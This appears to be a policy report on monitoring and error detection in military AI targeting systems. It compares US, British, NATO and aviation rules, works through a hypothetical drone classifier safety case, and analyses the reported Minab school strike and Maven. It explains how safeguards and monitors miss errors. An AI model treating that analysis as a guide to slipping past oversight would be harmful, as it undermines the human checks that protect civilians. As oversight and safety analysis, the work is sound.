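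This gives developers a reason to add monitors, because enough independent safeguards can move a component from category 2 to category 3. That changes its index from 1 to 2 and removes the requirement to analyze its code. The safeguards must actually be independent, so two monitors that both fail in fog would not qualify.

The additional work at index 1 also suits conventional software better than neural networks, because reading a network's code line by line would not reveal a gap in its training data. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises MIL-STD-882E more generally for doing little to define which safety measures suit which level of risk. A 2024 presentation from NDIA, a defence industry association, lists a review of the standard among a joint working group's tasks.

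### The changes of 2026

The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine describes a change much like the one from approval to cancellation. The department approved the doctrine in April 2026 but has not released it publicly. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but in future systems "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A ranking component in such a system would probably move from category 4 to category 2, which would require more analysis even if the component stayed the same.

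The chapter is about the future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It suggests that AI could corroborate target data by comparing it across several platforms, which would be a useful check if the platforms don't share the same error. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. Bloomberg could not tell whether the revision reflects lessons from the war with Iran, including the strike on the school in Minab.

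On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version had become public by early December, so the January 2023 version appears to still be in force.

NSPM-11 covers more software than the directive does. It requires all AI that the military and the intelligence agencies adopt, including decision-support tools and chatbots, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. The memorandum therefore gives the clearest general requirement for monitoring a tool like the one that produced the report on the Chinese ship, though it contains no error rates either.

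Its definition of robustness is harder to reconcile with some monitors. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", but an ODD monitor makes a component abstain outside those conditions. Unless the Pentagon treats a justified output of "unknown" as acceptable performance, a developer could score better on robustness by removing the monitor.

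### Guidance on testing AI

Directive 3000.09 makes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for guidance on how to test AI in weapons. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI. The White House will review the methods before any publication, and parts of them may be classified.

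Weaknesses in ordinary test policy also affect AI. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the Pentagon's policies on digital engineering and on testing within systems engineering lacked specific processes for applying leading practices to tests. The individual services' policies generally had the same gap.

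GAO also surveyed ten officials in 2026, each involved with a different AI weapon or tool. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, which recommend real-time monitoring. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable percentage, and some were at an early stage. Still, engineers have to decide early what data a system will record, because later monitoring depends on it. The office that helps manage training on the responsible AI principles had filled three of its ten positions.

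The directive also relies heavily on DOT&E, the independent test office, which sets standards for collecting data after fielding and directs additional tests after changes. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). With only a third of its funding, the office could hardly supervise frequent retraining of many models.

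A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers a related problem, software written with AI assistance. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and that people must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A monitor that can stop a weapon would presumably count as safety-critical. These checks help keep bugs out of the monitor, but they don't test whether it detects wrong labels.

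### Faster approval or stronger checks

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the effects of "imperfect alignment". The CSIS analysis makes a more detailed case for speed. It argues that indefinite caution is also risky, because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. It recommends that the United States start experimenting now in its own exercises and systematically evaluate where the systems fail. These experiments could improve monitors, because testers in an exercise know what each target really is.

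Project Agincourt, Hegseth's initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons, also relies on experience. Its leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat can reveal weaknesses that no test range would, such as a sensor that fails in dust or a link that the enemy can jam. It reveals silent failures less reliably, because the military records a strike on a mislabelled truck as a success if nobody inspects the wreck.

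Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September is one example of faster approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo says commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. It also says officials will issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

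The memo's concern about delay is reasonable, since a base without a working defence is also unsafe, and a second review of an identical system may find nothing new. But a material change can be hard to recognise, because it may be in the surroundings rather than the system, as with Patriot in 2003. The rule against repeated reviews is therefore safe only if someone compares the new conditions with those in the original tests, which the directive's monitoring regime is supposed to do.

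Critics worry that the revision of the directive will weaken such checks. In the case of weapons, they fear that a directive can change without a vote in Congress. EPIC, a privacy organisation concerned here mainly with civil liberties, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 affirms constitutional rights only in words.

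The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting much of the directive into law. Liang reports that the committee's June 2026 draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository might improve error detection the most, because engineers can't estimate how often a monitor misses errors in the field unless someone records the errors it missed.

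The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The bill still appeared to be under negotiation in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about the bill's support for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. If the Senate provisions fail this time, they may return. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which they are largely based, is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

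## British, European and international standards

It is unclear whether the American directive covers decision-support software, but the main British policy on military AI clearly does. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to object recognition in surveillance, software that proposes courses of action and some uses of large language models. It exempts common office tools only if their output poses little risk, so the exemption would be unlikely to cover a chatbot that an analyst used for an intelligence report on a ship's cargo.

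Such a report would also have to state that AI had helped to produce it. If the analyst followed this rule, the officials who planned to board the ship would have known from the start that AI was involved.

The Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936 its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The policy binds the ministry's own staff and uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended ones. Its cover note describes it as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Projects that can't yet comply have to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

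### Monitoring, limits and failures in JSP 936

Two clauses of JSP 936 require staff to monitor systems in service. They must monitor the environment to ensure that the system stays within its operational design domain (ODD), and the AI's performance to ensure that it stays acceptable. They must do both at an appropriate rate, which the policy leaves to each project. It doesn't require software to do the monitoring. For a drone that can fly into fog within minutes, an appropriate rate presumably means continuous monitoring, while a monthly review might be enough for a logistics planning tool.

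The duty to monitor performance is the harder one to meet in targeting. A visibility sensor can detect fog, but measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which may never become available. A team could track the classifier's average confidence instead, but the Air Force's 2021 target recogniser shows that this can reveal very little. An expert check of the output is also recommended, but not required, for important or risky decisions.

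The policy accepts that AI can't be expected to work reliably outside its operational design domain and will sometimes be wrong inside it. Developers must therefore define the operating context, explain it to operators and constrain what the system can do, for instance by area, time or function. They must also decide how the system should respond to unsuitable inputs they can reasonably expect, and demonstrate that it handles them safely.

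JSP 936 defines robustness as the ability to handle inputs outside the intended design and "respond appropriately". A classifier that answers "unknown" in fog can meet this definition, though the same answer might count against it under the American memorandum NSPM-11. The British wording therefore gives developers a better reason to build a monitor.

The policy tells developers to consider carefully whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (roughly, stop or keep working when something goes wrong). If a system already in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until the right people have reviewed it. This rule applies to the whole system, though, and somebody has to notice the bad behaviour first.

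### Targets and evidence

JSP 936 requires each project to define its own performance targets and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. It contains no error rates. When AI replaces people or older software, the project may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. Maven would fail this comparison with human analysts, based on the Pentagon's accuracy figures.

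Passing the test would not be enough, because an AI could match the analysts on average and still do much worse in fog. It may also process far more targets, and at the same error rate, ten times as many targets would produce ten times as many errors.

The policy requires developers to keep three separate sets of data. They train the model on the first and use the second to decide when it is good enough. A separate team uses the third to verify the result, and this set should include cases inside, on and beyond the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). After retraining, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new, since a model can lose one ability while learning another. This check is more useful for a classifier than the American instruction to look for new operating states. The policy also says that some uses of AI will be too hard to assure, and that AI "must not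 be adopted" for them.

### Named responsibility

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, all have now done so. The officer must ensure that every AI project has proper assurance. When a system moves from development to operations, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. The officers must also satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy, which could be difficult if the supplier won't share its test results.

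Every year, each organisation's board must send the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, a statement of assurance backed by auditable evidence. The level of risk determines who approves a project. The same official or, exceptionally, a minister approves projects with critical risks, while those with minor risks are approved within the organisation.

This rating uses the risk that remains when all the safeguards are "working as intended", so a project could add a monitor, assume that it works and get approval at a lower level. Reviewers need to ask for the monitor's missed-error rate, because a monitor can work as designed and still miss many errors, as the runway monitors did.

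The second part of JSP 936 contains more detailed guidance and may explain what an appropriate monitoring rate is. It is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a tool that helps project teams discuss AI ethics.

### Defence Standard 00-056 and the safety case

The Ministry of Defence uses contracts to bind companies that build classifiers, because a policy for civil servants doesn't bind them. These contracts often include Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), though the two sides can remove or change individual clauses when they agree the contract. JSP 936 requires projects to show compliance with this standard where appropriate, and with its companion for software, Defence Standard 00-055, which covers machine learning.

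Under British policy, a risk to life must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". This roughly means that the Ministry of Defence must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The principle is a strong argument for adding a cheap monitor that would prevent many wrong labels, even though no clause specifically requires one. The contractor supplies the evidence, but only an accountable person at the ministry can judge whether the risk is low enough.

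That evidence goes into a safety case, which Defence Standard 00-056 defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for clear weather therefore does not cover fog.

The standard ranks six kinds of safety measure, with eliminating the hazard first and monitoring last, below even protective clothing. Its examples of monitoring mostly concern equipment health and failure reports, so a monitor that automatically blocks a wrong label might count as an engineering control, which ranks third. In either case, the contractor should first try to remove the fault, for example with better training data.

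If the safety case relies on the monitor as an explicit safety function, the contractor must set a minimum requirement for it, either a probability of failure or a level of "design integrity", meaning how rigorously the contractor develops the monitor. The clause comes close to requiring a numerical target for each monitor, which the American directive does not. But design integrity is a poor substitute for a number if the monitor uses machine learning, because a carefully built monitor can still miss most errors.

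### A short safety case for a target classifier

Suppose a drone's software labels vehicles and sends any "missile launcher" label to an officer. The contractor claims that in daylight, over open ground and at heights of 500 to 1,500 metres, at most 1% of the launcher labels that reach the officer without a warning are wrong. Five smaller claims support this one (all the numbers are invented):

1. At most 3% of the classifier's launcher labels are wrong. An independent team tested it on 2,000 launchers and 2,000 other vehicles. It gave 2,000 launcher labels, and 44 of them were wrong.
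2. The monitor misses at most 20% of the wrong labels and rejects 10% of the right ones. In a larger test with 300 wrong labels, it missed 45.
3. After an alarm, the officer sees "unknown" instead of the label. Engineers analysed the code and deliberately caused faults to check this.
4. The software stops giving labels when the drone leaves the approved conditions. Test flights crossed every limit.
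5. The conditions in use resemble those in the tests. Staff compare the drone's logs with the test data every week.

The tests measured error rates of 2.2% for the launcher labels and 15% for the monitor. The claims allow for higher rates because the samples were limited. The 95% upper bounds are about 2.8% and 19%. Under the claims, at most 30 of 1,000 launcher labels would be wrong, and the monitor would let through 6 of these along with 873 correct ones. The error rate among the labels let through would be 0.7%, so the main claim seems to hold.

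A good reviewer would still reject this safety case. Half of the vehicles in the first test were launchers, but on a real road perhaps one in twenty is. Among 20,000 vehicles, the classifier would correctly label 978 of the 1,000 launchers and mislabel 418 of the 19,000 other vehicles as launchers. If the monitor performs as it did in the test, it would pass 880 of the correct labels and 63 of the wrong ones. The error rate among passed labels would be about 7%, seven times the limit, even though the classifier and the monitor are as good as before. The fifth claim was false, and comparing only weather and height in the logs would not have revealed it.

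Several clauses of Defence Standard 00-056 could expose such a flaw. The contractor must use methods that can find counter-evidence, must include diverse evidence so that one error doesn't invalidate the argument, and may have to write a "command summary" to inform commanders of the assumptions and limits the safety case depends on. The share of launchers in traffic belongs in that summary. Contractors who support a system in service must also review the safety case when operations differ from its assumptions. A note adds that with remotely operated systems it might not be obvious whether an incident has occurred, and calls automatic logging vital in such cases.

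### NATO's rules for safe states

NATO's AOP-52, *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016), is more specific about what software should do after it detects a fault. A standards retailer still lists the 2016 edition as current. Although AOP-52 often uses the word "must", it is "not a compliance document but a reference document", so its rules bind a supplier only if a contract or a national authority adopts them.

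The software should check that all inputs and outputs are reasonable before it carries out a safety-related function. It should also check that time-sensitive data are still valid. If two processors repeatedly fail to exchange data correctly, the software should alert the operator and stop the transfer until someone has run diagnostic checks.

When the software detects a potentially unsafe state, it should report to the operator what it found, what it did in response and the system's current state. The operator must not be able to clear a safety alert without taking corrective action or the further steps that the operation requires. A single action must be enough to cancel a missile launch and make the missile safe. If a person would react too slowly to prevent an accident, the software should return to a safe state automatically and report the failure.

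An operator must take at least two separate actions to start something dangerous. A system that strikes its top target if no officer cancels within 30 seconds would conflict with this rule, unless the operator had already taken two such actions to authorise the strike.

Some of NATO's rules fit machine learning badly. They require every line of code to correspond to a design requirement and a test, but the numbers inside a neural network don't correspond to individual requirements. The British standard acknowledges this problem and lets contractors use other arguments. NATO also prohibits safety-related functions from running on inputs that the software can't verify. Taken literally, this would stop a weapon from firing on a classifier's label, since no software can confirm beforehand that a truck labelled as a launcher really is one. A looser reading would require only a plausibility check,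 which a wrong label can easily pass.

### Civil aviation as a source of methods

Civil aviation has more detailed guidance on what to monitor. In an expanded concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks companies to build systems that check whether their inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution, and whether their outputs and stated confidence are within set limits. The systems should record the results and raise an alert if a check fails. The input check roughly combines two of the monitors from the runway experiment. The paper is guidance for companies that seek approval, and in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

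ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes runtime assurance, with essentially the same design as the Simplex architecture used on the F-16. Companies can use F3269 voluntarily, or an aviation authority can accept it as a way of meeting its rules.

A third document, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to set the standard process for certifying aviation products that contain AI. MAA (2025), a notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, describes it as still in development. The notice also mentions AMLAS, a method from the University of York that provides templates for machine learning safety cases.

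JSP 936 recommends that British military projects use civil standards where possible, provided they also deal with the "military delta", the ways in which military use differs. The largest difference is probably deliberate deception by an adversary. Under Defence Standard 00-056, the contractor must analyse where a civil standard diverges from the military one and propose how to resolve the differences.

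The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency published a white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, in May 2025, but member states don't have to follow its advice.

### International law and political promises

The binding international rules are general. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Britain but not the United States, also requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The treaty doesn't mention error monitoring, but a reviewer could hardly judge whether a weapon that selects its own targets is lawful without knowing how often it misidentifies them.

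The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses the subject more directly. The states that endorse it promise safeguards such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording is almost the same as in the American directive and has the same ambiguity. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding.

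The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on limits. In 2023, the participating governments agreed by consensus that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A weapon could check several of these limits itself, though the text doesn't require it to. Drafts from 2025 for a possible new agreement also mention self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms, which would be fallbacks for a weapon that has exceeded its limits.

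| Document | Who is bound | Runtime monitor required? | Numerical target? | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence staff | Monitoring is required, but not necessarily by software | Each project sets its own | A safe response that the project defines; withdrawal of a system that exceeds acceptable bounds |
| Defence Standard 00-056 | Contractors, if the contract includes it | No | A failure probability or an integrity level for each explicit safety function | Whatever the safety case specifies |
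| NATO's AOP-52 | Nobody, unless a contract or authority adopts it | Recommends checks on inputs and outputs | None for these checks | Return to a safe state and tell the operator |
| EASA concept paper | Nobody directly; guidance for applicants | Recommends checks on inputs, outputs and confidence | Depends on the safety assessment | Alert and record |
| ASTM F3269 | Companies that adopt it | Yes | Depends on the safety assessment | Switch to the backup controller |
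| Political Declaration | Endorsing states, politically but not legally | An ability to detect unintended consequences | No | An ability to disengage or deactivate |
| UN consensus text of 2023 | Nobody beyond existing law | No | No | Not specified |

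## The Minab school strike and errors in the reference data

On 28 February 2026, the United States struck a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not met its legal duty to verify the target before the strike. A US database still listed the site as a military facility, and the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, recommended it as a target for the first day of the war. Nobody has reported a malfunction in Maven, which apparently received a false record and passed it on.

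### What is known about the strike

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, which stood less than 100 yards from a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that had once belonged to an IRGC naval unit. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the school from the base appears between 2013 and 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, adds that the school had a website and appeared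 on Google Maps.

In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool not connected to the main target database, MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times report, describes MIDB as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

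According to a New York Times report cited by NDTV, the planners' pictures were seven years old and did not show the school. But the walls and the pitch already existed in about early 2019, when pictures of that age would have been taken. Either the pictures were older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised a school. Newer pictures would have helped in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

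AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. If so, this was a second false or doubtful claim to check, and it could have been much newer than the first. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considers the school building the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile aimed at the base that went astray. The White House rejected the mission's findings.

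Casualty figures still differ. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* cites Iranian authorities for a toll of 175, including 168 schoolgirls, while Gulf News cites Iranian state media for 168 dead in total. One of these reports may have confused the number of schoolgirls with the total. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports lower counts of 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, from Minab's prosecutor and 157 dead, including 123 children, from independent investigators.

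The Pentagon has not published its investigation, which began in March. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been all but complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to delay it until after the elections at the earliest. The House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to submit the report to the Armed Services Committee, but that period would not start while the investigation is officially open. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed. Nearly all public information about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

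### What Maven did, and what its users expected

Staff entered the Minab site and other candidates into Maven, which combines more than 150 data inputs, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, partly powers the American version of Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents. It is not public which component ranked the school, or how. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

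Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality.

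Palantir's answer may be a correct reading of the contract and still describe a safety problem. If users think that a monitor exists, they may check less themselves, and then the error gets through because neither side knows that nobody is checking for it. A "record age not checked" notice on the display would at least have corrected the false expectation.

The accuracy of roughly 60% that Air Force Times cites for Maven can't be used to judge the system's part in the strike. The figure dates from 2024 or earlier, so it may not apply to the version used in Iran. It also measures how well Maven identifies objects in images, whereas the label at Minab came from a database. Even a perfect object recogniser would not have changed that label if nobody had run it on a recent image.

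### People's errors or the machine's tempo

Former military officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame. The compound would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list that Central Command had built over decades. In their account, imagery analysts failed to recognise the changes, and other analysts missed public information about the school or did not add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can process far more information than people, and even an internet search could have found the school. Lawfare also attributes the problem to the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, regardless of whether that process included AI.

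The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September also blamed outdated data, along with haste and too much trust in Maven. The order for an overwhelming first attack left little time to confirm targets, and US forces hit more than 1,000 in 24 hours. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. A review was not mandatory, though officials thought it could have reduced the risk.

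These accounts are mostly compatible, because one explains how the error arose and the other why nobody caught it. The false record existed years before the war and went uncorrected through several unhurried reviews. A few more days in February might not have exposed it unless somebody had used them to look at new evidence.

A faster pace of strikes still makes an inaccurate target list more dangerous. Suppose 2% of the sites on the list have become civilian. A campaign that hits five listed sites a day would strike a civilian one about once every ten days, and commanders could learn from the first mistake and recheck the rest. A campaign that hits 1,000 on the first day would strike about 20 civilian sites before commanders had time to do so.

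Albergotti's sources are probably right that software could have found the school. That is a reason to build such a check, but it doesn't show that Maven had one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He was criticizing the commanders, and his role in creating Maven might make him lenient towards the software, but no published evidence contradicts him.

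### How a correct component repeats a false record

Suppose a component is designed to read each site's classification, combine it with other data and rank the sites by military value. If the record describes a site as an IRGC naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz, a high rank is the correct output, and the error was already in the data when the component started.

Good calibration does not help either. Suppose the list has 1,000 sites and 20 have become civilian. A component that reports 98% confidence for every site, including the school, is perfectly calibrated because 980 of its 1,000 labels are right. Calibration describes averages over many cases, and the component has no information that separates the 20 false records from the rest.

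Testers could miss all 20 errors if they take the "correct" answers from the same database. A component that repeats every record would then score 100%, and the 98% confidence figure would look slightly too low. To detect such errors, testers would have to check a sample of the sites against recent images or other fresh evidence, which takes much more work than comparing two files.

The same problem affects a chain of reviewers. If three people independently check fresh evidence about each site, and each catches 90% of the false records, they let through an average of 0.02 of the 20. If all three read the old classification instead, they let through all 20. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high as the target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If they all relied on the same MIDB entry, their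 agreement added little evidence that the classification was correct.

### The monitors from the earlier cases

The usual versions of monitors that detect poor images or fabricated text would probably not have stopped this recommendation. The conclusions below are inferred from how each monitor works, because nobody has published a test.

| Monitor | Probable result at Minab |
|---|---|
| Built-in test | No alarm, because no equipment had failed |
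| Operational design domain (ODD) monitor | No alarm, unless the approved conditions included a maximum age for data |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor | No alarm, because the record resembled those of other IRGC sites |
| Model confidence or internal values | No alarm, because nothing in the record was ambiguous |
| Repeated questions to a language model | No alarm, because every answer would rely on the same record |
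| Source checking | Approval if it searched only MIDB, an alarm if it also found the 2019 remarks or the school's website |
| Second model | The same answer from the same record, possibly a different one from a recent picture |
| Runtime assurance with a no-strike list | No alarm if the list did not include the school |

An OOD monitor might have done better with a current satellite image, because painted walls and play markings are presumably rare at naval bases. The football pitch alone would have been weak evidence, since soldiers also play football. For such a check, the system would have needed both the current image and a model trained to assess whole sites.

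### Checks on old records

The simplest addition is an age limit. If a fraction $\lambda$ of military sites turns civilian each year, the probability that a record is out of date $t$ years after somebody last confirmed it is

$$P(\text{out of date}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

At a hypothetical rate of 0.5% a year, the chance that a record is out of date is 3.4% after seven years and 9.5% after 20. To keep that chance below 1%, the system would have to refer every record older than two years to an analyst. The rate surely differs between a missile silo and a walled compound in a town, so the age limit should too.

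An age limit on target data has to count from the last observation of the site itself. Staff had reviewed the Minab building repeatedly, and if each review had reset the data's age, the record would have looked recent. It is unclear whether the US military enforced any age limit. According to The Decoder, some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, which suggests there was no strict limit then.

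Provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from, would supply that date. Each classification would be stored with the picture or report it was based on, its date and the analyst's name. A reviewer could then see that five approvals were all based on one old observation. But provenance only covers what the system can read. For software to attach the 2019 remarks to the MIDB entry, both would also have needed the same site number. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database. It is not publicly known what provenance Maven displays.

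Change detection software aligns two pictures of the same place, corrects for differences in light and season, and marks areas that still differ by more than a threshold. According to Albergotti's sources, the US military had computer vision that could do this, but commonly used it only after a human reviewer had flagged an anomaly. This order makes the software much less useful, because an anomaly such as a new wall is hard to notice without the comparison. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

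A comparison also needs an old enough picture to start from. If the older picture dated from 2019, both pictures would have shown the school, and the software would have reported no important change. The older picture would have had to predate the wall, and ideally come from when somebody last had good evidence that the building was military.

Checking the target against public maps and websites could have revealed the error without any new pictures, since the school was on Google Maps. The software would look up each target's coordinates and flag schools, hospitals and similar places. Searching within a fixed radius of the coordinates would also flag many real bases, because a base can have a school next door, as the IRGC installation in Minab did. The check therefore needs the outline of the target building. Public maps also contain mistakes, and an opponent could add false entries, so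 a match should lead to a review rather than automatic removal. The Los Angeles Times reports that targeting experts hope for such a check, so it was probably not routine before the strike.

Albergotti's sources said that Central Command would have removed the site from its target list if anyone had identified it as a school. A no-strike list would have helped only if it included the school, and it is not publicly known whether one did. If staff compile such a list from the same intelligence database as the targets, the list has the same gaps.

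As a last check, the software blocks a recommendation whenever a source contradicts the military classification, until a person has resolved the contradiction. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 listed sites are civilian, and that public maps show a civilian use at 18 of them but also wrongly show one at 3% of the 980 military sites. The rule would block about 47 recommendations, 18 of them for civilian sites, and miss the other two civilian sites. Checking 47 sites thoroughly is much more realistic than checking 1,000, even in a hurry.

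Blocking is also safer than a warning on a crowded screen, but it would delay about 29 legitimate strikes. A delay usually matters little for a fixed building in a planned attack, but it matters more for a mobile launcher that may leave within minutes. Designers could therefore apply the blocking rule only to fixed targets, which are also the most likely to have old records.

US doctrine has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether the command requested this vetting.

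After the strike, Palantir added a related function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and looks for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify a target. According to Torpey, it has reportedly already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from anonymous sources and doesn't include the number of false alarms or missed errors. It is also not publicly known whether the function can search the open web or databases that had no link to MIDB. Without such access, it could miss another error like the one at Minab.

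### What strike records from Somalia can show

Estimating how often such errors occur requires knowing what each target turned out to be. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses the public record to compare US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017. The military introduced Maven's computer vision at a base there that month, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian harm, published the study jointly with The Intercept in November.

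Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which cover two years on each side.

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the true share had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, a difference of about this size would appear roughly one time in four.

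A larger problem with the design is that the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the requirement of near certainty before a strike. More strikes under looser rules could explain the whole increase, even if AI had no effect. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar country with the new rules but without Maven, and the number of strikes that used Maven is classified. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

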